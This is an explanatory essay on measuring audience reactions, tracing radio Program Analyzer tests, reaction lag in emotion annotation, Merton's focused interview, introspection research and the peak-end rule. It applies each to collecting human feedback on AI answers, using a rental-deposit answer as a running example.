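Even when the meaning of a press is clear, it may not be clear which moment it refers to. Hollonquist and Suchman described three ways a reaction could fail to match what was playing at the time. An anticipatory reaction responds to something the listener expects. A carry-over reaction takes its direction from what came before. A lagging reaction starts some time after the episode that caused it.

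Commercials provided the clearest examples of anticipation. Reactions changed most in the first second of the commercial when the announcer began with "And now a word about ...", but in the fifth second when the announcer slipped into the sales message after a remark about the program.

One broadcast produced the reaction without a real commercial. The program had no sponsor, but the announcer promised listeners a commercial before a message explaining this. Likes fell from 25 to 10, and dislikes rose from 0 to 2. Most listeners believed a sales talk was coming. Anyone who matched the drop in likes to the words being spoken would have attributed it to the harmless introduction instead of the expected sales talk.

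Familiarity had a similar effect with music. A well-known song drew likes from its opening bars, whereas a new one usually began with no presses and gained likes gradually. So the score for an opening could depend on what listeners remembered of the rest of the song.

To study carry-over, the researchers used a variety program with ten applause breaks that averaged 10.5 seconds. The more people had liked an act, the more they liked the applause after it, with a correlation of +.75. Hollonquist and Suchman advised producers to spread their strongest material through a program, because a liked part softened the reaction to a disliked one, while two disliked parts in a row could drive listeners away.

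The correlation doesn't show how much of this was a change in judgement. People need time to release a button as well as to press it. If a listener took three or four seconds to release the green button after an act, about a third of the average applause break would be recorded as approval when the listener was still responding to the act. The listener might also have enjoyed the applause because the act deserved it, which would leave much the same record.

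Carry-over affects paid annotators too. *Affective Priming in Emotional Annotations and its Effect on Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) explains that annotators unconsciously compare each clip with those they have just experienced. Researchers often shuffle the clips, but an annotator still hears each one after some other clip. Shuffling can prevent one clip from always benefiting from the same predecessor, but it can't do this within a single AI answer, where the sentences have to stay in order.

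### How long do people take to react?

Hollonquist and Suchman found lag hard to identify on a profile, because a listener who pressed late might have been indifferent to the beginning. They got some idea of it by playing a program to people twice, and the peaks came 6.8 seconds earlier on average the second time. They pointed out that part of that shift was anticipation, so 6.8 seconds is not a measurement of reaction time. They also noticed that the delay was shorter where the listeners with the finer scale had registered intense likes.

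They wanted to keep these delays in the record because a producer could infer from a slow reaction that a scene had failed to make an immediate impression. Researchers who build systems to recognize emotion usually want to remove such delays so that they can match each label to the expression that prompted it.

In *Correcting Time-Continuous Emotional Labels by Modeling the Reaction Lag of Evaluators*, Mariooryad and Busso (2015) measured the delay directly. They picked five moments in recorded conversations where a person's emotion changed clearly, then looked for when each of six annotators moved the cursor. The average lag was 3.18 seconds for activation (their term for arousal) and 3.45 seconds for valence. Most lags were between one and six seconds.

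The spread of the lags matters more than their average. At one of the five moments, all the annotators who responded on activation did so within two seconds. At another, valence ratings moved between 1.40 and 9.92 seconds later. The same annotator could be quick at one moment and slow at the next. For activation, the standard deviation of an annotator's lags across the five moments averaged 1.73 seconds, compared with 1.30 seconds among different annotators at the same moment. Knowing who pressed would therefore remove only some of the uncertainty about the lag. Five clear moments are a small and favorable sample, and reactions to subtler ones may well be slower.

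Khorram, McInnis and Mower Provost (2019), in *Jointly Aligning and Predicting Continuous Emotion Annotations*, trained a neural network to predict annotators' ratings from the sound of speech and to learn how far the ratings lagged behind it. With only one delay, the learned value usually fell between 1.5 and 3.5 seconds. Predictions improved when different kinds of sound could have different delays, and good performance required at least 8 delays for arousal and 16 for valence. Allowing delays of up to 7.5 seconds helped, but for laughter, performance fell considerably once the permitted delay exceeded 2.5 seconds for arousal or 1.5 seconds for valence.

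These are inferences from what improved the predictions, and a network with more delays can also fit the data more freely. But the result for laughter is plausible, since people recognize a laugh almost at once, while a doubtful claim takes longer because the listener has to understand it first.

Some of the trouble comes from the physical task of tracking. *Generating Labels for Regression of Subjective Constructs using Triplet Embeddings* (2019) describes tests in which people tracked the intensity of a green color. The researchers controlled the color, so they knew the correct answer at every moment. Participants' reaction times varied, and they overshot fast changes, drifted over time and had difficulty staying level when the color stayed the same.

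### Which words would get the blame?

Suppose an AI system reads this advice about a rental deposit aloud: "Your landlord can deduct money for damage but not for ordinary wear. You have ninety days to dispute the deduction. Start by asking for an itemized list, and keep a copy of everything you send." The listener knows that the limit is thirty days and presses the red button 11.1 seconds after the voice begins.

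At 150 words a minute, each word takes 0.4 seconds on average. A developer would subtract the assumed lag from the time of the press and credit the press to the word at that moment.

| Assumed lag | Moment credited | Word at that moment | Apparent complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1 seconds | "and" | The advice about keeping copies |
| 2 seconds | 9.1 seconds | "asking" | The advice to ask for a list |
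| 5 seconds | 6.1 seconds | "days" | The deadline |

With a two-second correction, the developer would mark sound advice as a fault and miss the false deadline. The developer would find the error only with the five-second correction. Two seconds might have been right for another listener or a simpler mistake. If the developer knows only that the lag was between one and six seconds, the press could refer to any of fourteen words, from "You" at the start of the second sentence to "itemized" in the third.

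More presses would help locate the fault, but they would still be spread out. If people's lags had a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, about two-thirds of the presses would typically fall within a three-second band, or seven to eight words. A developer might do better to attribute a press to a whole sentence or divide it among several possible causes, as some learning algorithms do with delayed feedback.

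Even if we knew exactly which moment a press referred to, its cause would still be uncertain. In some fast sequences of short scenes, radio listeners pressed red during the music because it drowned out words they were still trying to take in. They had no complaint about the music itself. In the deposit example, the listener might just as easily dislike the voice.

### Correcting the lag

The simplest correction moves every reaction earlier by the same amount. For *Introducing CALMED* (2023), a dataset about emotion in children with autism, parents watched videos and pressed a button when they recognized an emotion. The researchers set the emotion's start one second before the press. One second is at the bottom of the range that Mariooryad and Busso measured.

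Mariooryad and Busso instead estimated the lag from the data. They used mutual information, which measures how much one set of figures reveals about another. They moved the annotators' ratings back in steps of 40 milliseconds, up to 15 seconds, and at each step calculated how well the ratings matched the movements of the speaker's face. The estimated lag was the shift with the best match:

estimated lag = the τ that maximizes I(facial movements; ratings moved back by τ)

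When several shifts produced a peak, they used the shortest. The estimates for eight annotators, averaged over the emotional dimensions, ranged from 2.27 to 9.81 seconds.

They had no independent record of the true lag, so they tested the correction by training a program to classify the emotion in each stretch of speech. In one test with two classes, a program using facial movements was right 55.8 percent of the time with unshifted ratings. Shifting the ratings by a fixed two seconds raised this to 62.9 percent, and by three seconds to 63.1 percent, while using the estimated lag gave 63.0 percent. *Impact of annotation modality on label quality and model performance* (2022), citing earlier work by Mariooryad and a colleague, likewise notes that a constant shift usually performed as well as the more elaborate method.

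So a rough correction is good enough to improve a large set of labels, but not necessarily to interpret a single press. The median stretch of speech in these recordings lasted 2.76 seconds, less than the average lag, so a small error could move a reaction to a different stretch.

The method also needs a signal to match. When Mariooryad and Busso estimated the lag from the sound of the voice instead of the face, the match was much poorer and the estimates were inconsistent. An AI voice has no face, and its sound may not change when it states a wrong deadline.

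Calibration looks more practical. In *Impact of annotation modality on label quality and model performance*, researchers inserted six examples of laughter into each annotation task. They knew when the laughter started and stopped, so they could calculate each annotator's average delay and subtract it from the rest of that person's labels. A developer could similarly insert answers with an obvious mistake at a known second. But people would probably notice an obvious mistake faster than a subtle one, so the correction would be too small for the errors that are hardest to find.

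### Do people report changes better than levels?

Two people can use a scale differently and still notice the same events. One may rate a conversation as mildly positive throughout and the other as very positive, while both raise their ratings at the same joke. *Emotions as Ambiguity-aware Ordinal Representations* (Wu, Barthet and colleagues, 2025) cites findings from several disciplines that people agree more on whether an emotion is rising or falling than on how strong it is. Annotators can also give similar ratings but disagree about the direction of change.

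Wu and colleagues tested whether computers predict ratings better when researchers represent the ratings as changes, and found that it depended on the scale. For recordings of gameplay, where annotators turned a wheel up or down without limit, representing changes worked better on both of their measures. For conversations rated between −1 and +1, the advantage was in predicting relative changes. These tests measured how well models perform, so they support the claim about human agreement only indirectly.

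Still images provide more direct evidence. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts scored images and also compared them in pairs. They agreed more when comparing, in all fifteen combinations of image category and attribute judged. The advantage was largest for overall quality and smallest for color, which suggests that comparison helps most when the standard is vague. *A Novel Method for Human Bias Correction of Continuous-Time Annotations* uses extra comparisons between selected stretches of time to correct continuous ratings recorded in real time. In a test with known correct values, this brought the estimates closer to those values.

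Some annotation tools therefore record only change. One of them, BTrace, looks much like the old studio test. According to *PAGAN* (2019), annotators mark an increase or a decrease, and the screen shows their earlier marks as red and green blobs. But a green mark in BTrace means an increase, whereas a radio listener held the green button for as long as they liked what they heard. The radio tape records both changes and states, since the start and end of each press show when the listener's reaction changed, and its length shows how long the reaction lasted.

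Agreement about change may also depend on what people are tracking. In *The Ordinal Annotation Game*, Pinitas (2026) compared people who followed the intensity of a color or the pitch of a sound with people who rated how engaging they found video game clips. For every three-second window, Pinitas recorded whether each person's rating rose, fell or stayed the same, and took the most common answer as the consensus. People whose ratings changed more often matched the consensus more closely for color and pitch, but less closely for engagement.

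Only five researchers rated the games, while twenty people rated color and pitch, and the games were far more complicated. Anyone who changes a rating often also has more chances to differ from a majority whose ratings aren't changing. Pinitas therefore relies on the reversal between the tasks, since the calculation was the same for both, and describes the link with the type of judgement as an association rather than a proven cause. Approving of an AI answer is more like judging engagement than judging pitch, so a listener who presses often may be reporting real reactions that few others share. Averaging the presses would remove those reactions along with the mistakes.

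## What did Merton's interview add to the buttons?

The Program Analyzer recorded when listeners were pleased or annoyed, and an interviewer then had to find out why. When Merton visited the studio in 1941, he thought the interviewer did this badly. He later recalled that the interviewer paid too little attention to the specific reactions on the tape and steered people's answers without meaning to. When staff replayed parts of the program, the interviewer also failed to get listeners to describe freely how they had felt the first time.

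*Hypothetical Machines* (Lemov, 2010), a history of postwar social science and its methods, describes the questioning as both too directive and too free. The interviewers led people towards answers and neglected topics they needed to cover. It is hard to correct one fault without making the other worse. Asking repeatedly about one line of dialogue may suggest that something was wrong with it, but people left to talk about anything may never mention that line.

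Merton already had some practice from a summer job in 1932, when he interviewed homeless people in Boston as a graduate student. According to *Interviews of a Special Type* (2023), a chapter on the origins of his interview method, he began writing the method down in mid-1943, when he thought the army might draft him. The chapter also reports that the scholar Peter Simonson has criticized Merton and later writers for not acknowledging Herta Herzog, a colleague of Lazarsfeld's who contributed to this kind of interviewing before the war. Lemov likewise describes Herzog and Merton refining the method together in interviews with soldiers.

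### How a focused interview works

Merton and Patricia Kendall published the method in 1946 as *The Focused Interview* and expanded it into a manual with Marjorie Fiske in 1956. Researchers first study the film, broadcast or pamphlet. They divide it into parts, note its themes and predict how people will react. Then they question people who have seen, heard or read it.

This preparation helps an interviewer notice what a person leaves out. If a soldier describes a war film in detail but never mentions its most violent scene, an interviewer who knows the film can ask about the omission. Even wrong predictions are useful, because the interviewer can then try to explain why the actual reaction differed from the expected one. Merton and Kendall also wanted to know which parts of the material people had responded to, why some groups reacted differently from the majority, and how an experiment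 had produced its effects.

They judged an interview by several criteria. The table applies them to the radio comedy described earlier. Many of the children disliked the scene where Harriet giggles.

| Criterion | What the interviewer tries to do | A suitable question |
|---|---|---|
| Non-direction | Let listeners raise what mattered to them | "What stood out for you in the program?" |
| Specificity | Connect a reaction to a particular part of the program | "You pressed red just after the second scene began. What were you hearing then?" |
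| Range | Cover parts and reactions that the listener has not mentioned | "We've talked about Harriet. What about the scene at the dance?" |
| Depth and personal context | Find out how the listener felt and what in their own life made it matter | "How did you feel when she giggled, and what did it bring to mind?" |

Merton and Kendall advised interviewers to start with open questions and keep narrow ones for later. "Was Harriet too childish?" is specific, but if the interviewer asked it first, nobody could tell whether the listeners would have thought of "childish" themselves.

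Oberemko and Terentyeva (2018) divide the criteria into two groups. Range and specificity concern how well the interview covers the material, while depth and personal context concern the impression the material made on the person. A developer would need both kinds of information about the answer on the rental deposit. To correct the false deadline, the developer only needs to know which sentence the reader objected to. But if the reader found the whole answer cold because they were afraid of their landlord, only a question about their situation is likely to reveal that.

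### Questioning ten people at once

Hollonquist and Suchman described the interview after a Program Analyzer test as a set of individual interviews held at the same time. Interviewing ten listeners separately would have taken too long, but they wanted each listener's own view, with as little influence as possible from the interviewer or the rest of the group. They thought it was too early for firm rules but offered some practical advice.

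The interviewer should start with a general question, such as "Number 4, what did you think of the program?" (staff identified the listeners by number). When the group starts to run out of answers, the interviewer should turn to the places on the tape with unusually high approval or disapproval. Occasionally the interviewer could also ask whether others shared one person's reaction. For example, if Number 6 would have turned off the radio during the patrol scene, the interviewer could ask for a show of hands from others who would have done the same.

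Some listeners denied pressing the red button because they did not want to admit to a minority opinion. Hollonquist and Suchman advised interviewers to put the group at ease before questioning individuals, and to keep the tape in view as evidence. The visible tape made denial harder, but it also showed the whole group the presses each listener had made in private. A show of hands has a similar weakness, because someone who hides an unpopular reaction is unlikely to raise a hand first.

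The researchers advised interviewers to replay any passage that listeners had forgotten. They thought it was usually unhelpful to ask listeners how to improve the program, because making a broadcast was so unfamiliar to them that their imagination "balks at this point". They preferred to leave solutions to writers and producers. The advice against asking for improvements applies less well to AI text, because many readers can rewrite a clumsy paragraph even if they could not direct a radio play.

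The interviews were most useful when people had pressed the same button for different reasons. In the middle of the teenage comedy, likes fell and dislikes rose when the story moved to Ann's home. The profile could not have shown that the children disliked this part for different reasons. Some resented the sudden change from humor to serious talk, while others objected to "another of those family discussions" and to the slow dialogue. A smoother transition might have satisfied the first group, but the second wanted a different scene.

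Another program told the life story of a European politician as a pupil of the devil. The devil narrated it but did not say who he was until the end. Dislikes peaked every time he appeared. A producer who saw only the profile might have replaced the actor. Hollonquist and Suchman found that most listeners could not work out how the narrator fitted in or whether to take him seriously, so the better remedy was to identify him sooner.

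### What the Army experiments found

The Army wanted the *Why We Fight* films to inform recruits and make them more willing to fight. An interview could explain why people disliked a scene, but it could not establish whether the films had done either. Hovland and his colleagues tested for both effects with controlled experiments.

The textbook *Milestones in Mass Communication Research*, by Lowery and De Fleur, describes the experiments on *The Battle of Britain*. Some companies of soldiers saw the film, and the researchers matched them with companies that did not, using characteristics such as age, region of birth and test scores. Most of the men answered a questionnaire before the showing and another a week after it, both presented as a general survey of opinion. To check whether the first questionnaire had influenced the results, the researchers questioned another 1,200 men only afterwards.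 In all, 4,200 soldiers took part.

| What the soldiers knew or thought | Did not see the film | Saw the film |
|---|---|---|
| Knew why the Germans failed to destroy British planes on the ground | 21% | 78% |
| Believed that the Germans bombed Britain in order to invade and conquer it | 43% | 58% |
| Believed that British resistance prevented the invasion | 48% | 70% |
| Wanted to join the fighting overseas | 38% | 41% |
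| Thought unconditional surrender was important | 60% | 62% |

The film taught the men facts and changed how they interpreted the events it covered, but it did little or nothing for their willingness to fight. The researchers treated a difference of about six percentage points as statistically significant, and the differences in the last two rows are well below that. Attitudes towards the British barely changed either. Lowery and De Fleur call all of these differences negligible, although the difference on whether the British were doing all they could to win was seven points, just above the threshold.

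The other films produced much the same pattern. A 1949 summary of the research in Items, the bulletin of the Social Science Research Council, describes tests of one film's effects both soon after the showing and much later. By the later test, the men had forgotten some of the facts, but some of the changes in opinion had lasted or even grown. Button presses during the film could not have recorded an effect that was still developing weeks afterwards.

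Fewer than 10 percent of the soldiers gave any of the films a poor review, according to Lowery and De Fleur. So a film could please almost everyone who saw it and still fail at its main purpose. Similarly, people reading an AI system's explanation of a medical condition or a contract may press green throughout without understanding the subject any better, and a developer would have to test their understanding to find out.

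### What the soldiers' interviews were for

The Research Branch also held informal group interviews with 150 soldiers who had not taken part in the experiments. Some noticed that the film showed the same German plane being shot down several times. Others thought the men in genuine footage of Hitler and his staff were Hollywood actors. Lowery and De Fleur think the interviews added little to the questionnaires beyond complaints like these.

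Results from the Program Analyzer give some support to the complaint about the plane. The researchers also used the machine in Army theaters with *The War*, a series of short newsreel-style films, and audiences there disliked repeated shots too. They were more interested in real military action than in people talking, and questionnaires about the same films gave similar results.

More ambitiously, Merton and Kendall wanted to use interviews to explain the results of experiments. In a passage Lemov quotes, they called the focused interview a "useful near-substitute" for a series of experiments. They accepted that it was far less exact, but thought it could supply plausible hypotheses about which parts of the material people had responded to.

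Interviews could help researchers choose which scenes to test. An experiment on a 50-minute film shows only the effect of the whole film. To find out which parts were responsible, the researchers would have to show different versions to different groups. If a film has ten parts and each can stay in or come out, there are 2^10, or 1,024, possible versions. If soldiers keep mentioning the same two scenes in interviews, the researchers can start with four versions (with both scenes, with neither, or with only one of them).

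The interviews produced possible explanations for the soldiers' reactions, but an experiment is still needed to choose among them. Suppose some soldiers said they distrusted the film because they thought the footage of Hitler was acted. The researchers could add a caption saying the footage was genuine, show the film with and without the caption to separate groups, and compare how much each group believed. If the caption made no difference, the soldiers' explanation was probably wrong, even if they gave it sincerely.

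Some effects are almost impossible to discover through interviews alone. Items describes an experiment in which some soldiers heard only one side of an argument and others heard both. The two-sided version was more persuasive for men who had initially disagreed and for men of greater intellectual ability. It was least effective for less able men who already agreed. No soldier could have reported this pattern, because each had heard only one version and didn't know how the others had reacted.

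### An interview without a machine

Merton's study of the 1943 war-bond marathon showed that the interview could work without the buttons. On September 21, the singer Kate Smith spent some eighteen hours making repeated appeals on CBS radio. Merton, Fiske and Alberta Curtis studied her campaign in *Mass Persuasion* (1946). They first analyzed the texts of her appeals, then interviewed a hundred people who had heard some of them. They also separately polled nearly a thousand people.

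Many listeners took Smith's long day at the microphone as proof that she was sincere. They believed she was wearing herself out for the war effort, and contrasted her with celebrities who only wanted publicity. This would have been hard to record with a button, because the impression depended less on any one sentence than on knowing that she had been broadcasting since the morning and was still going.

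The interviews had a different weakness because, without a tape, the researchers had to rely on what people remembered, and people remember striking moments better than ordinary ones. The interviewers knew what Smith had said in each appeal, but not how a particular listener had felt while she said it. The book, as quoted by Lemov, called this kind of study "a prelude to experimentation" because it gave researchers a realistic basis for choosing what to test.

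A chatbot conversation is easier to study in one respect, because the software can save the complete text. An interviewer can read it beforehand, as Merton's team read Smith's appeals, and then ask the user about particular passages. But the transcript records only what the user wrote and received, so if the user winced at the third paragraph and typed nothing about it, the interviewer has to ask to find out.

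### The imaginary introspectometer

In the 1956 manual, Merton and his co-authors briefly imagine an "introspectometer", a machine that would make up for gaps of this kind. It would record everything a person perceived during an experience and synchronize this with a record of the situation. The result would be like a film of the person's stream of experience. They considered the Program Analyzer one of the first steps towards such a device.

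The person would have to be unaware of the machine, because knowing about it might distort the experience. The manual warns in a footnote, quoted by Lemov, that the device would create "a collective nightmare" if anyone used it for anything other than disinterested inquiry. That exception offers little reassurance, because the Program Analyzer was already used commercially, and a developer that secretly recorded its users' reactions would have commercial reasons too. The radio listeners at least knew about the test and chose when to press.

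Even a perfect introspectometer would leave the causes of a feeling uncertain. If it showed that a child heard Harriet giggle and then felt irritated, that would not prove the giggle caused the irritation, since the child might already have been tired of the scene.

### Do people know why they reacted?

Lemov reports that Merton thought the interview gave "almost privileged access to people's states of mind and affect". Hollonquist and Suchman similarly wrote that an interviewer could "fairly easily" discover the real basis for a listener's judgement by asking exactly why they had pressed the button, but later psychologists found reasons to doubt this.

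The best-known challenge is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their studies, shoppers inspected four identical pairs of stockings and chose the best. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right and only 12 percent the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it might have influenced them when the researchers asked directly.

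Another of their experiments is closer to judging a script or an AI answer. People read an extract from a novel in which a mother accidentally drowns her baby, either with or without a particular descriptive passage. The passage made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that readers reported, yet most people who had read it said it had increased the impact. A radio producer who asked these readers which passages worked would have received a clear answer that the experiment did not support.

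Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their reactions by applying general theories about what affects people, rather than by observing their own minds. They found that outsiders who guessed what would influence someone tended to give the same reasons as people who had been through the experience. Radio researchers could have run a similar check by giving the script to people who had not taken part and asking them to guess why listeners disliked a scene. If the guesses had matched the listeners' reasons, the researchers might have learned little from the interviews beyond common opinion.

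Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that the standard was unfair. Nisbett and Wilson had compared groups that experienced different things, but each participant knew only one version and so couldn't observe the difference between groups. Similarly, a soldier who heard one side of an argument couldn't know how the other side would have affected him. Smith and Miller also objected that the theory was hard to disprove, because a correct explanation could always count as a lucky guess.

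K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon drew a more useful distinction in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They argued that people can report fairly accurately what they are paying attention to or have just noticed, but are less reliable when asked about something they never noticed, because they have to infer an answer. By this standard, "What did you think the narrator was?" is a good question for a listener who has just heard the devil program. "Would you have liked it more if he had introduced himself?" calls for a prediction, which the producers could test by changing the script.

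The tape may have helped listeners remember, but it could also have encouraged them to invent explanations. In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked participants to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces. Sometimes the experimenter secretly handed them the face they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the switches, and many explained a choice they had not made. A listener who had pressed red by accident might have explained the press just as fluently when an interviewer pointed to the mark on the wall.

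Better interviewing may reduce the problem. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2013 with an interviewer who helped participants go back over the moment of choosing in detail. These participants detected 80 percent of the switches, compared with 33 percent without this help. The result is encouraging for Merton's approach because it suggests that people's access to their own reactions depends partly on how an interviewer questions them. But it is much easier to verify that someone noticed a switched photograph than to verify why they preferred a face, and the experiment gives less evidence about their reasons.

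### Written reasons from raters

Some AI developers ask raters to write down their reasons. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Zhilin Wang and colleagues at the chipmaker Nvidia collected more than 40,000 comparisons of AI responses, along with the raters' written explanations of their preferences. In the deposit example, a rater might write that A was better because of its draft letter. This would be more informative than a bare vote for A, but nobody could ask the rater whether they had noticed the wrong deadline.

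In related work the same year, Wang and colleagues made more direct use of written comments. Annotators described the strengths and weaknesses of a response, and other annotators used those comments to revise it. The researchers then trained one model to write comments and another to make the revisions. Together they scored 92.7 on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests judged by an AI model, slightly above the best systems compared at the time. The result suggests that written criticism can help a system improve its answers, but it doesn't establish that people correctly identified what caused their preferences.

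A requirement to give reasons can also change the judgement. In *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), Tyler McDonnell and colleagues asked online workers to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search and to copy out the text that supported their decision. Across about 10,000 judgements, copying out the text made the workers' judgements more reliable, and experienced workers took no longer. A rater who had to copy out the sentence with the deadline would probably be more likely to check the deadline.

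Asking people to explain their judgements can make those judgements less reliable when they are a matter of taste. In a 1991 study, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste and rate five strawberry jams. The average correlation with expert tasters' ratings was .55 for students who just rated the jams, and .11 for students who first analyzed why they liked or disliked each one. Wilson and Schooler thought the second group had concentrated on qualities that were easy to put into words. The radio researchers had avoided this problem by recording reactions first and asking for reasons later. An AI developer could collect feedback in the same order, although raters who know they will have to justify their choice may still prefer the response that is easier to defend.

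There is also evidence that raters of AI text can mistake one quality for another. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023), Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo varied how assertive the responses were, and people found fewer factual errors in the assertive ones than they should have. A rater who wrote "more accurate" beside such a response might honestly report an impression that came from its tone. A developer who trained a model on that explanation would teach it that the response was more accurate, when it may only have been more assertive.

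### Interviews conducted by AI

Cost has always limited interviewers. Merton's team questioned a hundred people about Kate Smith, and the interviewer in the radio studio had to question ten listeners together. An AI system can question thousands of people separately and, unlike a form with a comment box, ask each one follow-up questions.

Friedrich Geiecke and Xavier Jaravel tested this approach in *Conversations at Scale* (2024), using a language model to interview people by text. Sociologists who assessed the transcripts judged them roughly comparable to those of an average human expert working under the same conditions. This finding concerns how well the model conducted the interviews, not whether the people it questioned explained themselves accurately.

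In December 2025, Anthropic introduced Anthropic Interviewer, a system in which its model Claude plans an interview, talks with each participant for about ten to fifteen minutes, and helps human researchers analyze the transcripts. The researchers also review the interview plan. The first study asked 1,250 professionals how they used AI at work, and nearly all of them said afterwards that the conversation had captured their thoughts well. Anthropic then used the system for a much larger study and published the results in 2026 as *What 81,000 People Want from AI*.

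One result from the first study shows why it isn't enough for participants to be satisfied. Anthropic sorted people's accounts of their work into augmentation, where AI helps someone do a task, and automation, where AI does the task for them. The interviews suggested a split of 65 percent augmentation and 35 percent automation. Anthropic's earlier analysis of actual Claude conversations found 47 percent augmentation and 49 percent automation. The two groups of users differed, and people may revise an AI system's work after the conversation ends, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone misreported. But it would be unwise to treat the interviews as a record of what people did.

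These conversations were also much broader than a focused interview. Anthropic asked about people's experience of AI in general, while Merton's method requires a particular experience that the researchers have already analyzed. To apply it to a single response, an AI interviewer would need to see the response and any parts the user had marked. It could first ask what stood out, and ask about the deadline later if the user had not mentioned it. An interviewer that agreed warmly with every complaint would repeat the fault Merton noticed in 1941, because its agreement would encourage users to complain more.

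AI makes it much easier to test the reasons people give. Hovland's team could not easily remake a 50-minute film to check one soldier's explanation. If users say they disliked the draft letter because it sounded too stiff, a developer can have the system rewrite only the tone, check that the facts are unchanged, and show the two versions to separate groups of new readers. If both groups like their versions equally, stiffness was probably not why the first users disliked the letter.

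## Do momentary reactions add up to a judgement of the whole?

Hollonquist and Suchman complained that listeners who filled in a questionnaire gave too much weight to the end of a program. The Program Analyzer score avoided this by averaging reactions over time, with every second weighted equally. Psychologists have since recorded people's reactions during an experience and compared them with their verdicts afterwards, to find out which moments affect the verdict.

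### Two rules for combining moments

If someone rates n equal stretches of an experience as r₁, r₂ and so on up to rₙ, the simplest prediction of their overall verdict is the average:

average = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

The peak-end rule uses only the most extreme rating and the last one:

peak-end = (r_peak + rₙ) / 2

A listener might rate each of five parts of a spoken answer about a rental deposit from 0 to 10. In Response B, a dull caveat might get a 2 and an excellent draft letter a 9.

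| Response | Ratings in order | Average | Peak-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, even throughout | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B, ending with the letter | 4, 2, 3, 7, 9 | 5 | 9 |
| B, ending with the caveat | 4, 3, 7, 9, 2 | 5 | 5.5 |

All three are equally good when judged by the average. Under the peak-end rule, B is far better than A if B ends with the letter, but barely better if B ends with the caveat.

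People might also add up their ratings. The total differs from the average when experiences vary in length, because another mildly pleasant minute always raises the total but can lower the average.

### Film clips with green and red lights

In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) gave 32 students a device similar to the radio buttons, a sliding knob that turned on up to seven green lights for positive feelings or up to seven red ones for negative. The students moved the knob while watching short film clips, and a computer recorded its position every second. After each clip, they marked on a line how much pleasure or discomfort they had felt overall.

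Six of the test clips were pleasant, such as penguins diving off a glacier, and six were unpleasant, such as an amputation. Each clip had a short version and a long one, about three times the length. The clips had almost no plot, so the researchers could change the length without changing the content much.

The sum of a student's peak and final ratings had an average correlation of .78 with their verdicts on the pleasant clips and .69 with those on the unpleasant ones. The correlations for clip length were only .13 and .25, and they nearly disappeared once Fredrickson and Kahneman controlled for the peak and the ending. They called this duration neglect.

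One clip showed waves breaking on a beach. Viewers' average rating stayed positive throughout, yet those who watched for 100 seconds rated it lower overall (45 out of 100) than those who watched for 29 seconds (51). Only 16 people saw each version, so the difference may be due to chance, but if viewers had added up their pleasure, the longer version should have scored much higher.

The study doesn't show that people ignored everything between the peak and the end, because the researchers had chosen clips to produce fairly steady feelings, so the peak, the ending and the average were often close together. They also calculated the average and found that it added nothing new. In a second experiment, 96 students ranked the clips without using the knob, and length again had little effect, so using the knob had not caused people to neglect length.

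Fredrickson and Kahneman summarize earlier work that leaves the same question open. People read reports of someone else's discomfort, made every five minutes, and judged the series 2-5-8-4 less unpleasant than 2-5-8, although the longer series added five minutes of discomfort.

| Discomfort reported | Total | Average | Peak-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-5-8 | 15 | 5 | 8 |
| 2-5-8-4 | 19 | 4.75 | 6 |

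The total predicts the wrong order, while the average and the peak-end rule both predict the right one. The example is therefore evidence against adding, but it doesn't show which of the other two rules people followed.

### Pain and advertisements

In a cold-water experiment by Kahneman, Fredrickson and two colleagues, people held one hand in water at 14 °C for a minute. In another trial, they did the same with the other hand and then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by one degree. Most chose to repeat the longer trial. Here too, the extra 30 seconds raised the total discomfort but lowered the average.

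In a 1996 study, Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman asked 154 patients having a colonoscopy and 133 having lithotripsy, a treatment that breaks up stones in the body, to rate their pain every minute. The colonoscopies lasted between 4 and 67 minutes. An hour after the procedure, the researchers asked the patients to judge the total pain. Their answers correlated much more closely with the worst pain and the pain of the last three minutes than with the length of the procedure.

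Patients whose procedures ended badly might have differed from the others in some other way, so Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) randomly assigned 682 colonoscopy patients to a normal procedure or to one with a milder ending. In the second group, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for a short time at the end, which was uncomfortable but less painful. The milder ending made patients remember the whole experience as less unpleasant, but only by half a point on a ten-point scale (4.4 compared with 4.9).

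Advertisements are closer to the programs that CBS tested. In the first of three studies in *Patterns of Affective Reactions to Advertisements*, Baumgartner, Sujan and Padgett (1997) found that viewers' overall judgements depended mostly on the peak and the final moment. Viewers also preferred advertisements that made them feel better more quickly. Length mattered little by itself, although longer advertisements had an advantage if they built towards a peak. The third study showed experimentally that extra length could raise or lower the overall judgement, depending on how it changed the peak and the ending.

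### How well does the peak-end rule hold up?

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 results from this research. The peak-end measure correlated at .58 with people's overall verdicts (95 percent confidence interval .49 to .66), so it accounts for about a third of the variation in them. It predicted the verdicts better than the beginning, the least intense moment or the trend did. Duration had practically no effect.

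However, the plain average did about as well as the peak-end measure. The research gives good reason to doubt that people add up their reactions, but much less reason to think they ignore the moments between the peak and the end.

*End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviews the exceptions. When people judge a whole day, their average mood best predicts their judgement, and they largely ignore how the day ended. The average was also the best predictor for holidays of 2 to 16 days and for experiences with complex mixtures of feelings. A study of meals found duration neglect but hardly any effect of the peak or the ending. Duration matters more when something draws attention to it, and the influence of the peak and the ending fades over several weeks.

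Li and colleagues conclude that the peak-end rule has the greatest advantage for intense experiences that divide clearly into parts. Advice about a rental deposit is rarely intense, so the average may predict a listener's overall judgement at least as well. A rater who can reread the text also depends less on memory than a patient looking back on a procedure.

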